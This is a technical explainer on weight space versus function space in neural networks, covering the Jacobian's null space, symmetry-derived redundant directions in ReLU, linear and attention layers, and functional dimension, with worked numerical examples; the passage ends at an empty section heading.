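# Weight space, function space and the null space of a neural network's Jacobian

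## What are the weight-space and function-space views, and how does the Jacobian connect them?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights and biases. The weights multiply the signals that pass from one unit to the next, and the biases shift the total that each unit receives. Training searches for values that give good outputs on a collection of examples. A trained network can be identified either by listing its weights and biases or by specifying its output for each input. The list is a point in weight space, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the set of all possible weight values. The rule from inputs to outputs is a point in function space.

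Different points in weight space can represent exactly the same function, so it may be possible to change a network's weights in some directions without changing its behaviour. We can look for such directions near a given network by differentiating its outputs with respect to its weights. The resulting matrix is the Jacobian. Its null space consists of the weight changes that leave the outputs unchanged to first order, meaning that any effect they have shrinks faster than the change itself.

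### From a list of weights to a function

Take a feedforward network, in which signals run in one direction only, with one input, two hidden units ("neurons") and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by a weight, adds a bias and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two results plus a last bias:

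f(x) = r·ReLU(ax + b) + s·ReLU(cx + d) + q

These seven numbers, in a fixed order, form the parameter vector θ = (a, b, c, d, r, s, q). A parameter vector in general has p entries, and a layer with m inputs and n neurons contributes n(m + 1) of them, so here p = 4 + 3 = 7. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedfoward ReLU Neural Networks*, work through this architecture at θ = (2, −5, −1, 4, 1, 1, 1), where f(x) = ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(−x + 4) + 1. (Their version puts one more ReLU around the output, which changes nothing here because the sum never falls below 1.)

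The realization map sends a parameter vector to the function that the network computes. It rarely reaches every function, because p parameters can describe at most a p-dimensional family of functions, and function space usually has infinitely many dimensions (Miani, 2026, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*). The map is also not injective, since several parameter vectors can give the same function. All the parameter vectors that give the same function form a fibre of the map. Fibres can be enormous. For example, if the weights and biases of the last layer are all zero, the network outputs zero whatever the earlier layers contain (Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs, 2019, *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*).

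### Distance in weights and distance in outputs

Swapping the two hidden neurons of the seven-parameter network, each along with its outgoing weight, changes θ to (−1, 4, 2, −5, 1, 1, 1). The function stays the same at every x because the swap only reorders the two terms of a sum. Yet the Euclidean distance between the two parameter vectors is √180, about 13.4, close to the maximum of 14 for two vectors of length 7. Raising the last bias from 1 to 2 moves θ a distance of only 1 but changes the output at every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of the transformations that change a network's weights but preserve its function, also uses neuron swaps as its opening example.

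The effect persists through training. *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) trained copies of a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons. The copies started with the same weights, but with the neurons shuffled by anything from 0 to 511 swaps. The distance between the trained weights rose with the number of swaps, and the paper concludes from this that Euclidean distance alone is not a meaningful way to compare networks.

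Something similar holds for networks that start from unrelated random weights. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers, with different random seeds, to sort elliptic curves into two classes. Every pair agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves. Konda then moved in a straight line from one model's weights to another's and recorded the lowest accuracy along the path. Over all 1,225 pairs, this minimum averaged about 44%, compared with about 99% at the two ends. Since the classes were nearly equal in size, 44% is no better than guessing. Konda did not match up the two models' neurons first, so differences in neuron order alone may explain much of the drop, and agreement on a class label is weaker than equality of outputs. Still, straight-line geometry in weight space is clearly a poor guide to which of these models behave alike.

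Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, measured the distance between two networks' functions as the root-mean-square difference between their outputs over inputs drawn from the data. A few hundred inputs are enough to estimate this distance to within a few percent. The researchers trained an image classifier from three random starting points and tracked the distances between the runs in both weight space and function space. The runs started far apart in weight space and drifted further apart, but in function space they started at nearly the same place and followed nearly the same path until later in training. A given change in the weights changed the function more at the start of training than at the end, and for most of training, epochs (passes through the data) with larger weight changes tended to have smaller function changes.

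One implication does survive. Berner and colleagues note that the realization map is locally Lipschitz: near any given parameter vector, and over a bounded region of inputs, the outputs change by at most a constant times the change in the weights. Nearby weights therefore give nearby functions. The converse fails even when one may choose, for each function, the most convenient weights that produce it. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks of fixed size* (2018) contains a proof that some sequences of networks have outputs that shrink uniformly to zero while every choice of weights for them grows without bound. Berner and colleagues give a version with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

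gₖ(x₁, x₂) = k·ReLU(kx₁) − k·ReLU(kx₁ − x₂/k²)

For inputs between −1 and 1, the arguments of the two ReLUs differ by at most 1/k², so the output never exceeds 1/k in size. But the slope is k² in a thin wedge of inputs where only one neuron is active. Each active neuron contributes its incoming weight times its outgoing weight to the slope, so any two-neuron network that computes this function must have at least one weight of size 0.7k or larger.

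### The Jacobian on a set of inputs

Since small weight changes do give small output changes, one can ask how small, direction by direction. Pick n inputs, and stack the network's k outputs on each of them into a single vector F(θ) of nk numbers. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F with respect to θ. It has nk rows and p columns: each row is the gradient of one output on one input, and each column records how all the outputs respond to one parameter. For the seven-parameter network on the inputs 1, 3 and 5, it looks like this:

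| Input | a | b | c | d | r | s | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros mark places where a neuron is inactive, so that small changes to its weights have no effect.

The rank of J is the number of linearly independent rows. The kernel, or null space, of J is the set of parameter changes v with Jv = 0, and its dimension is the nullity. By the rank-nullity theorem of linear algebra, the two numbers add up to the number of columns:

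rank J + nullity J = p

The three rows above are independent, so the rank is 3 and the nullity is 4. One vector in the null space is (2, −5, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0). Its product with the row for x = 5 is 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, and the other two rows also give zero. Moving the parameters along this vector enlarges the incoming weight and bias of one neuron and shrinks its outgoing weight to compensate.

Some of this nullity comes from testing only three inputs. The rank cannot exceed nk, so a network with more parameters than tested outputs has a nullity of at least p − nk. Grigsby and colleagues show that adding inputs raises the rank in this example to 5 but no higher, so two directions remain in the null space whatever inputs are tested. Miani likewise distinguishes weights that give the same function everywhere from weights that agree only on a finite set of inputs.

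The reason for caring about Jv is the first-order Taylor expansion. For a small number ε,

F(θ + εv) = F(θ) + εJv + terms of order ε²

Each entry of Jv adds up, over all the parameters, the sensitivity of one output to a parameter times the amount by which that parameter moves. J therefore maps a direction in weight space to a pattern of output changes. *The role of parameter Jacobians in the stability of network outputs* (2026) uses this map to study frozen and pruned weights. Restricting the weights to certain directions amounts to replacing J with JP, where P is the projection onto the directions that remain. For steps of finite size, J only approximates the change in outputs. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) splits each training step into several component directions and uses J to predict each one's effect on the outputs. The components add up exactly to the step in weight space, but their predicted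 effects add up only roughly to the observed change in outputs.

Some derivatives of a ReLU network do not exist, because ReLU has a corner at zero. This seldom matters, since Grigsby and colleagues prove that for almost every parameter vector, the network is smooth in its parameters at almost every input. There are exceptions, such as the one-neuron network ReLU(ax + b) at a = b = 0, which is not smooth in its parameters at any input. The kernel of J also omits the most familiar redundancy, which is swapping neurons. A swapped copy of a network lies in the same fibre, but swapping is a discrete change and derivatives capture only continuous ones. Dong and Cheng (2026) explain this in terms of groups in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, where they note that permutations are discrete and so contribute no infinitesimal directions.

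### A network with two weights

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, use an example small enough to draw:

f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₂x)

Set w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, and take an input x above 0. The neuron is active, so f(x) = w₁w₂x = 6x. The derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂x and the derivative with respect to w₂ is w₁x, which gives

J = (3x, 2x)

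A change v = (v₁, v₂) lies in the kernel when 3v₁ + 2v₂ = 0, so the vector (2, −3) spans the kernel. The rank and nullity are both 1, and they add up to p = 2. Adding more positive or negative inputs would not change the kernel, because positive inputs would add rows proportional to the existing row and negative inputs would add rows of zeros.

The weights enter the function only through their product, so the fibre is the curve w₁w₂ = 6 with both weights positive. (If both are negative, the product is still 6, but the neuron is inactive for positive x.) Dividing w₁ and multiplying w₂ by the same positive number α gives another point on the curve. Differentiating (2/α, 3α) at α = 1 gives (−2, 3), which is the kernel direction with its sign reversed, so the kernel is the tangent line to the fibre at (2, 3).

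A straight step along the kernel direction (2, −3) is tangent to the curve of constant product, so it moves off the curve. After a step of t times (2, −3), the weights are 2 + 2t and 3 − 3t, and their product is 6(1 − t²). The terms in t cancel, as expected from the Jacobian, but a t² term remains. The table compares this drift with the effect of steps of the same length along (3, 2), which is perpendicular to the kernel.

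| t | Length of step | Weights along (2, −3) | f(x) | Weights along (3, 2) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, 3) | 6x | (2, 3) | 6x |
| 0.01 | 0.036 | (2.02, 2.97) | 5.9994x | (2.03, 3.02) | 6.1306x |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | (2.2, 2.7) | 5.94x | (2.3, 3.2) | 7.36x |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | (3, 1.5) | 4.5x | (3.5, 4) | 14x |
| 1 | 3.61 | (4, 0) | 0 | (5, 5) | 25x |

At t = 0.1, moving in the null direction reduces the output by 1%, while moving in the other direction changes it by 23%. At t = 1, the step in the null direction reaches (4, 0), where the output is zero for every input. The fibre passes through (4, 1.5) instead, and following it rather than its tangent would have kept the output at 6x throughout.

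### The matrices JᵀJ and JJᵀ

Multiplying J by its transpose gives two square matrices, one for each order of multiplication. JᵀJ is p × p and acts on parameter changes. For squared error, it is the Gauss-Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the curvature of the loss. JJᵀ is nk × nk and acts on output changes. In the two-weight network with inputs 1 and 2, J has rows (3, 2) and (6, 4), so JᵀJ has rows (45, 30) and (30, 20), and JJᵀ has rows (13, 26) and (26, 52). Both matrices have eigenvalues 65 and 0.

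JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose v is an eigenvector of JᵀJ, so that JᵀJv = λv, with λ not zero. Multiplying by J gives JJᵀ(Jv) = λ(Jv), and Jv cannot be zero, because then λv would be zero too. So Jv is an eigenvector of JJᵀ with the same eigenvalue, and the same argument works in the other direction. The two matrices can have different numbers of zero eigenvalues, since JᵀJ has p − rank(J) and JJᵀ has nk − rank(J).

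JᵀJ has exactly the same kernel as J, and the proof takes two lines:

- If Jv = 0, then JᵀJv = Jᵀ0 = 0.
- If JᵀJv = 0, then 0 = vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖², so Jv = 0.

The expression vᵀJᵀJv in that proof has a meaning of its own. Roy and colleagues measure the distance between two nearby parameter vectors by the summed squared difference of their outputs, and the Taylor expansion turns this into

‖F(θ + εv) − F(θ)‖² = ε²·vᵀJᵀJv + terms of order ε³

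JᵀJ thus assigns to each direction v the length ‖Jv‖, the rate at which the outputs change along it. Geometers call JᵀJ the pullback metric because it carries the ordinary distance between outputs back to weight space. For a single input x, the vectors (2, −3) and (3, 2) have the same Euclidean length, √13, but their pullback lengths are 0 and 13|x|. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) applies the same construction to the internal features of an image model, where directions in the kernel also have length zero.

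A metric must give every nonzero vector a positive length, so JᵀJ is only a pseudo-metric when J has a nonzero kernel. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, note that this is normal for networks with more parameters than they need. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive multiple of the identity matrix to JᵀJ. This makes the matrix invertible by giving the null directions some length, but the result no longer measures output change alone.

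The lengths also vary from place to place, even within a fibre. The weights (6, 1) compute the same function as (2, 3), but there J = (x, 6x), and the nonzero eigenvalue of JᵀJ is 37x² instead of 13x². The length of a longer path is the sum of the local lengths along it. The whole curved fibre has length zero. The straight path from (2, 3) to (4, 0) leaves along the kernel, so its rate of change starts at zero, but the rate grows as 12tx, where t is the fraction of the path covered, and the total length is 6x.

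JJᵀ is the tangent kernel, often called the "neural tangent kernel". Its entries are inner products between the output gradients of pairs of inputs; in the two-weight network, the entry for positive inputs x and x′ is 13xx′. The tangent kernel describes how outputs change during training. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss in weight space is Jᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. A gradient step of size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀg and, to first order, the outputs by −ηJJᵀg. A plain gradient descent step has no component in the null space of the current J, because if Jv = 0, then the inner product of v with Jᵀg is (Jv)ᵀg, which is zero.

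### Other meanings of "kernel" and "Jacobian"

In "tangent kernel", the word "kernel" has an older meaning, a function that compares two inputs, rather than a null space. The matrix JJᵀ also has a null space, but it consists of output patterns, not weight changes. For the two-weight network at inputs 1 and 2, this null space contains (2, −1), because the outputs can only move in the ratio 1 to 2 and (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2).

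The term "Jacobian" is also ambiguous. Many papers use it for the derivative of the outputs with respect to the inputs, which shows how the output responds when the data change and the weights stay fixed. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) compares the two matrices, each with its own null space. One null space contains changes to the data that leave the output unchanged to first order, and the other contains changes to the weights that do the same. In the two-weight network, the input derivative is 6 and has no null direction. The chain rule connects the two kinds of derivative. As Miani explains, the part of J that belongs to one layer is the product of the input derivatives of all later layers and the weight derivative of the layer itself. For example, the entry 2x in J = (3x, 2x) is the product of the output layer's input derivative, 2, and the hidden layer's weight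 derivative, x.

Kristiadi and colleagues use "Jacobian" for another matrix, the derivative of a change of coordinates on weight space, such as replacing a variance with its logarithm. This matrix is square and invertible, so its null space contains only the zero vector. The change of coordinates, which they call reparametrization, relabels every point in weight space but doesn't move any network to a different point. Roy and colleagues use nearly the same word for moving from one set of weights to another that computes the same function.

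## Where do redundant directions come from, and how many does an architecture have?

The null direction of the two-weight network came from differentiating a rescaling of its weights. The same calculation turns any continuous symmetry of a network into null vectors. These vectors span the whole kernel in some networks but only part of it in others.

### From a symmetry to a null vector

Take a family of transformations gₜ of weight space, one for each number t near zero. Suppose that g₀ leaves θ where it is, that gₜθ moves smoothly as t changes, and that every gₜθ computes the same function as θ. Then on any set of inputs,

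F(gₜθ) = F(θ) for every t.

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of the left-hand side at t = 0 is J times the velocity at which gₜθ leaves θ. If v is this velocity, then

Jv = 0.

The argument holds for any inputs, so v stays in the kernel however many inputs one adds. A symmetry with several independent adjustable numbers gives one such vector for each number. These vectors can vanish or become linearly dependent at points that some of the transformations do not move.

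For a ReLU neuron, let w be the incoming weights, b the bias and u the outgoing weights. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, multiplying w and b by eᵗ and u by e⁻ᵗ does not change the function. The velocity of this rescaling symmetry at t = 0 is

v = (w, b, −u),

with zeros for every parameter that does not belong to the neuron. The seven-parameter network at θ = (2, −5, −1, 4, 1, 1, 1) has two hidden neurons, which give the vectors (2, −5, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 4, 0, −1, 0). They have no nonzero entries in common, so they are independent, and they span the two-dimensional kernel that remains after adding enough inputs.

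In deeper networks the vectors overlap, because a weight between two hidden neurons is outgoing for one and incoming for the other. They are still independent if every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight. To see why, suppose that the vectors, multiplied by coefficients cᵢ, add up to zero. A nonzero weight from the input to a first-layer neuron i appears only in that neuron's vector, so cᵢ times the weight is zero, and cᵢ = 0. For a nonzero weight from first-layer neuron j to second-layer neuron i, the sum contains (cᵢ − cⱼ) times the weight. Since cⱼ = 0, cᵢ must be zero too, and the same step works for each later layer. Such a network therefore has at least as many independent null directions as hidden neurons.

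The form of the null vector depends on the activation. Dong and Cheng consider activations for which multiplying the input by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. If the activation squares its input, the outgoing weights must be multiplied by e⁻²ᵗ, and the null vector becomes (w, −2u).

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), another common activation, has no such scaling property. Grigsby and colleagues cite older proofs that a tanh network's function determines its parameters up to two operations: reordering the neurons in a layer and flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Both operations are discrete, like the neuron swap in the seven-parameter network, so they add nothing to the kernel, even though a layer of 512 neurons has 512! reorderings. A tanh network with typical weights has no null directions once one tests enough inputs.

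### Linear layers and attention heads

Rescaling works in ReLU networks because multiplying by a positive number before the activation has the same effect as multiplying after it. Most other linear maps do not have this property. When two layers have no activation between them, any invertible matrix can replace the rescaling.

Consider a linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x with m inputs, h hidden units, k outputs and no biases. For any invertible h × h matrix M, the matrices MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹ have the same product as W₁ and W₂. Let M = exp(tA), where A is any h × h matrix. Differentiating at t = 0 gives the null vector

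(AW₁, −W₂A).

Since A has h² entries, there can be h² independent redundant directions, compared with only h from ReLU rescaling. With 10 inputs, 3 hidden units and 10 outputs, p is 60 and the nullity is normally 9. The number of remaining directions, 51, is the dimension of the set of 10 × 10 matrices of rank 3, which are the functions this network can compute.

The nullity is less than h² when the hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output. With 20 hidden units instead of 3, p and h² are both 400, but the network can compute any 10 × 10 matrix, so the rank is 100 and the nullity is 300. The nullity is 100 less than h² because some matrices A generate transformations that do not move the weights. These are the matrices for which AW₁ and W₂A are both zero, and they form a space of dimension (20 − 10)(20 − 10) = 100.

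Transformers contain pairs of linear maps of this kind. An attention head compares the vectors at different positions in a text and moves information between them. Suppose each vector has D entries and the head has size h. The head multiplies the vector x at one position by a query matrix Q and the vector y at another position by a key matrix K, both h × D, and takes the inner product of the results:

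score = (Qx)ᵀ(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy

The attention scores depend on Q and K only through the product QᵀK, so replacing them with MQ and (M⁻¹)ᵀK, for any invertible M, leaves the scores unchanged. The corresponding null vectors are (AQ, −AᵀK), where A is any h × h matrix, which gives h² independent directions. The head also has a value matrix V, which selects what to copy, and an output matrix O, which writes the result back. The function depends on these only through the product OV, which adds another h² directions. The total is 2h² per head, provided that all four matrices have rank h. For D = 768 and h = 64, the head has 8,192 null directions and 196,608 weights, or one null direction for every 24 weights.

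These figures depend on details of the architecture. Many transformers encode position by rotating the queries and keys through angles that grow with the position in the text. The matrix M must then commute with the rotations. If different pairs of coordinates rotate at different speeds, only h redundant query-key directions remain, here 64 instead of 4,096. In a head without such rotations, a bias on the keys adds the same amount to every score for a given query. The softmax, which turns scores into proportions, is unchanged by a common shift, so all h entries of the key bias are redundant.

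### Dead, duplicated and disconnected neurons

The null directions from symmetries exist at almost every setting of the weights, but others exist only at particular settings. The simplest examples of these others occur in networks with one hidden layer, m inputs and one output, where each hidden neuron has m + 2 parameters: m incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight.

A dead neuron is inactive on every input, so small changes to any of its m + 2 parameters don't affect the output. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, only its other m + 1 parameters are redundant, because changing the outgoing weight does change the output. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, raising the outgoing weight of one and lowering that of the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Shifting their incoming weights and biases in opposite directions, in proportions that make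 the effects cancel, also leaves it unchanged to first order. Together with the two rescalings, and after allowing for overlap, these changes give a duplicated pair m + 3 null directions.

| Hidden neurons | Null directions | For m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One typical neuron | 1 | 1 |
| One neuron with zero outgoing weight | m + 1 | 2 |
| One dead neuron | m + 2 | 3 |
| Two duplicates, counted together | m + 3 | 4 |

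Duplicates and zero outgoing weights require exact coincidences, so they have probability zero if the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, but dead neurons can occur with positive probability. From the second hidden layer on, a neuron's inputs are outputs of ReLUs, so they are never negative. If all of the neuron's incoming weights and its bias are negative, it can never become active, even after a small change to the weights. When positive and negative signs are equally likely, Grigsby and colleagues calculate that a given neuron is dead in this way with probability 1/2^(1+w), where w is the width of the layer before it. In a network of ten layers with ten neurons each, the chance of at least one such neuron is between 4% and 5%. With twenty layers of twenty neurons, it is below 0.02%. These are lower bounds on the chance of a dead neuron, because neurons can also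 be dead for other reasons. Many more may be inactive on a particular finite set of inputs.

Dong and Cheng exclude such cases to describe the kernel exactly. They study shallow networks without biases, f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), whose activation σ has the scaling property described above. The orbit of θ is the set of all points reachable from θ by reordering and rescaling neurons. At points the paper calls regular, the kernel is exactly the tangent space of the orbit, so there is one null direction per hidden neuron and no others. Treating each orbit as a single point then gives a smooth space in which every direction changes the function to first order.

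The paper defines regular points as those where the kernel equals the tangent space, so the equality is not a result about them. This definition is stricter than the other common meaning of "regular", which is that the rank of J is constant around the point. The substantive question is which networks have regular points. Dong and Cheng list what rules them out: vanishing neurons, neurons whose incoming weights point in the same direction, and other linear dependence among the neurons' outputs and their derivatives.

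For ReLU networks with at least two inputs, a short argument shows that almost every point is regular. Suppose that every aᵢ and wᵢ is nonzero and that no two of the wᵢ lie on the same line through the origin. To first order, changes δaᵢ and δwᵢ alter the output at x by

Σ (δaᵢ·(wᵢ·x) + aᵢ·(δwᵢ·x)), summed over the neurons that are active at x.

When x crosses the boundary wᵢ·x = 0, where neuron i switches on, this sum jumps by aᵢ(δwᵢ·x). No other neuron switches at a typical point of the boundary, so if the sum is zero everywhere, δwᵢ·x must be zero all along the boundary. Therefore δwᵢ = ξᵢwᵢ for some number ξᵢ, and the sum becomes Σᵢ (δaᵢ + ξᵢaᵢ)·ReLU(wᵢ·x). The terms have kinks on different boundaries and cannot cancel, so each coefficient must be zero. This means δaᵢ = −ξᵢaᵢ, so the change is a combination of rescalings.

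The result is different for the quadratic activation σ(z) = z², which Dong and Cheng use as their most explicit example. The network's function then depends on the weights only through the symmetric matrix Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. If w₁ changes by a small multiple of a₂w₂ and w₂ changes by the same multiple of −a₁w₁, the contributions of the two neurons cancel and the matrix stays the same to first order. This change is not a rescaling unless w₁ and w₂ are parallel, and parallel neurons have other redundancies. So a quadratic network with two or more neurons has no regular points if the symmetry group includes only reordering and rescaling. The kernel can match the tangent space of an orbit only if the group also includes these rotation-like changes.

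### Functional dimension and its upper bound

Counting the redundant directions of the function as a whole requires a rank that does not depend on a choice of inputs. Grigsby and colleagues define the functional dimension at θ as the largest rank of J over all finite sets of inputs at which the network is smooth in its parameters. Since J has p columns, p well-chosen inputs are always enough to reach this maximum. The number of redundant directions at θ is p minus the functional dimension. The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest value at any θ.

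For a ReLU network with H hidden neurons, the rescaling symmetry leads directly to an upper bound. At almost every θ it supplies H independent null vectors, whatever the inputs, so the rank of J is at most p − H. The rank cannot be higher at the exceptional points either. If it were, J would contain a square block of more than p − H rows with a nonzero determinant. The determinant would stay nonzero under small changes to θ, and some of those changes lead to typical points, where such a block cannot exist. Hence, at every θ where the functional dimension exists,

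functional dimension ≤ p − H.

Each hidden neuron has one bias, so p − H is the number of weights plus the number of output biases. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 407,050 parameters. Rescaling makes 512 of them redundant, which is only about 0.13%.

Grigsby and colleagues show with the seven-parameter network that the functional dimension can vary from place to place. Their version has a ReLU around the output:

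f(x) = ReLU(r·ReLU(ax + b) + s·ReLU(cx + d) + q)

With two hidden neurons, the bound is 7 − 2 = 5. Suppose first that d is negative and the other six parameters are positive. The function is then flat at height q until x = −b/a, rises with slope ra until x = −d/c, and has slope ra + sc after that. It is described by two bends, two slopes and a height, and these five numbers can vary independently. The functional dimension is 5, and the two redundant directions are the two rescalings.

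Now suppose that c and s are positive and the other five parameters are negative. One such setting is θ = (−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1), where the function is zero up to x = 2 and equals x − 2 after that. Everywhere in this part of weight space, the function has one bend and one slope, so the functional dimension is 2 and there are 5 redundant directions. They can be read from the Jacobian. At the example setting, its row for an input x above 2 is

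(0, 0, x, 1, 0, x − 1, 1),

and its rows for inputs below 2 are zero. The parameters a, b and r of the first neuron account for three null directions, since their columns contain only zeros. The fourth is the rescaling of the second neuron, (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, −1, 0). The fifth is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1), which raises the second neuron's bias and lowers the output bias to compensate.

This drop depends on the final ReLU. The first neuron is active for x below −1, where it only makes a negative total more negative, and the final ReLU turns that total into zero. Without the final ReLU, the function at the same θ would have two bends, two nonzero slopes and a height, and the functional dimension would be 5 again.

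The conditions on the signs are strict inequalities, so the region with 5 redundant directions is open and has positive volume, and randomly chosen weights can land in it. A ReLU network's outputs are only piecewise polynomial in its parameters, so the typical functional dimension can differ from piece to piece. If the outputs were a single polynomial in the parameters, the functional dimension would be the same at almost every θ.

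### Which architectures reach the bound?

Some architectures have more redundancy than rescaling accounts for, whatever their weights. Grigsby and colleagues prove this for chains in which every layer, including the input and output, has width 1. Such a network can only produce functions with at most one sloping piece between two flat ones, or a single flat piece joined to a sloping one. Four numbers are enough to describe any of these functions: the positions of two bends and the heights of two flat pieces. With four or more layers of weights, the functional dimension is exactly 4, however long the chain. A chain with 100 layers of weights has 200 parameters and therefore at least 196 redundant directions, while rescaling accounts for at most 99, one for each hidden neuron.

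Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that the functional dimension is exactly p − H for every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. The output layer can have any width and has no ReLU applied to it. Earlier proofs assumed either that layers never widen or that the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar also point out a gap in the proof for wide hidden layers, which relies on kinks that later layers may erase from the output.

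Their own proof uses the geometry of these kinks. A first-layer neuron switches on or off across a flat boundary in input space, which is a line if there are two inputs. A later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron, because the signals reaching the later neuron change slope there. So when two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. A procedure by Rolnick and Kording uses these crossings to work out the layers and their weights from the function alone. It requires that each boundary be visible as a kink in the output and that the boundaries of any two neurons in adjacent layers cross.

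Grillo and Montúfar construct a network that meets both conditions, one layer at a time:

1. They place the boundaries of the first-layer neurons close together and almost parallel, so that they cut a region of input space into slabs without meeting inside it.
2. They choose which side of each boundary is the active one so that at least one neuron is active at every input in the region. Two neurons can do this by facing opposite ways, but one neuron cannot.
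3. For the next layer, they find a boundary that crosses all the first-layer boundaries when traced back to input space. They give each neuron in the new layer a slightly shifted copy of it, again with at least one neuron active everywhere.
4. They zoom in on a smaller region where the layers so far act as a single linear map, and repeat the third step for the following layer.

The second step keeps the kinks visible. If all the neurons in a layer were inactive in part of the region, the output would be constant there and any kinks from earlier layers would disappear.

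Both conditions still hold after small changes to the weights, so they hold throughout an open set. For typical weights in this set, the only other typical weights with the same function come from reordering and rescaling neurons. Reordering is discrete, so it adds no dimensions, and rescaling adds H. The functions therefore form a family of dimension p − H, which is the bound.

The theorem does not settle the case of architectures with a layer of width 1. Such a layer reduces its input to one number, so the boundaries of later neurons cannot cross each other in the required way. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that every architecture has some θ with only finitely many equivalents, apart from reordering and rescaling. They add that if this were true throughout an open set, architectures with a width-1 layer would also reach the bound. The long chains are a counterexample to that stronger version,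 since their functional dimension stays at 4.

### Redundancy without removable neurons

Redundancy beyond rescaling does not always mean that a smaller network could compute the same function. It does for dead neurons and duplicates, since one can delete a dead neuron or merge two duplicates. But Grillo and Montúfar prove that it does not in general, using architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the input and output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. Each of these has an open set of parameters where there are at least two redundant directions besides the rescalings, even though no network with fewer neurons in any of its hidden layers can compute the same function.

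The extra directions come from a small linear network inside the ReLU network. Suppose two neurons in the last hidden layer have positive incoming weights and biases. Their inputs are outputs of ReLUs and so are never negative. Both neurons are therefore always active, and their ReLUs have no effect. Let B be the matrix of their incoming weights and biases, and C the matrix of their outgoing weights. The two neurons affect the network's output only through the product CB, which stays the same if B is replaced by MB and C by CM⁻¹, for any invertible 2 × 2 matrix M close to the identity. These matrices M form a four-dimensional family. Two of the dimensions are ordinary rescalings of the two neurons, and the other two are the extra directions.

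The last step is to show that both neurons are necessary. Merging them into one would not work in general, because CB normally has rank 2 and a single neuron contributes only rank 1. (This is why the construction needs at least two outputs.) Grillo and Montúfar rule out smaller networks that compute the function in some other way by comparing dimensions. The functions from their open set form a family of dimension p − H − 2, which is two below the maximum. Removing a hidden neuron lowers the maximum by at least the combined width of the two neighbouring layers, which is three or more. The smaller networks can therefore produce only a thin subset of the family, and discarding that subset leaves an open set of parameters whose functions no smaller network can compute.

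The smallest architecture the theorem covers has two inputs, hidden layers of two and four neurons, and two outputs. It has 28 parameters and 6 hidden neurons. In the open set from the first theorem, it has 6 redundant directions and its functions form a 22-dimensional family. In the open set from the second theorem, it normally has 8 redundant directions and the family has dimension 20.

Both kinds of parameters therefore occur with positive volume in the same architecture. Grillo and Montúfar note that this cannot happen with polynomial activations, because if one typical θ is determined by its function up to the standard symmetries, so is every other typical θ. For ReLU networks, they leave open how much of weight space each kind occupies. The nullity at typical weights is thus at least the number of hidden neurons, but the architecture alone does not determine how far a trained network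 exceeds that minimum.

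## How does the null space depend on the inputs used to compare outputs?

Testing one more input adds k rows to J, so a weight change v must satisfy k more equations to stay in the kernel. A change that failed the old equations still fails, so the kernel can shrink or stay the same, but it cannot grow. If J(x) stands for the k rows that belong to a single input x, then

ker J = ker J(x₁) ∩ ker J(x₂) ∩ … ∩ ker J(xₙ).

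Grigsby and colleagues call the rank of J on a finite set of inputs the batch functional dimension. It reaches the functional dimension when the inputs cover enough of the input space, and a large number of inputs does not guarantee this. In the seven-parameter network f(x) = ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(−x + 4) + 1, only the second neuron is active at inputs below 2.5. The row of J for such an input is

(0, 0, x, 1, 0, 4 − x, 1) = x·(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 1).

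The Jacobian rows for inputs below 2.5 are all linear combinations of the same two vectors, so even a million such inputs give a rank of only 2 and a nullity of 5. The five inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 give the maximum rank of 5.

### Null directions from a shortage of outputs

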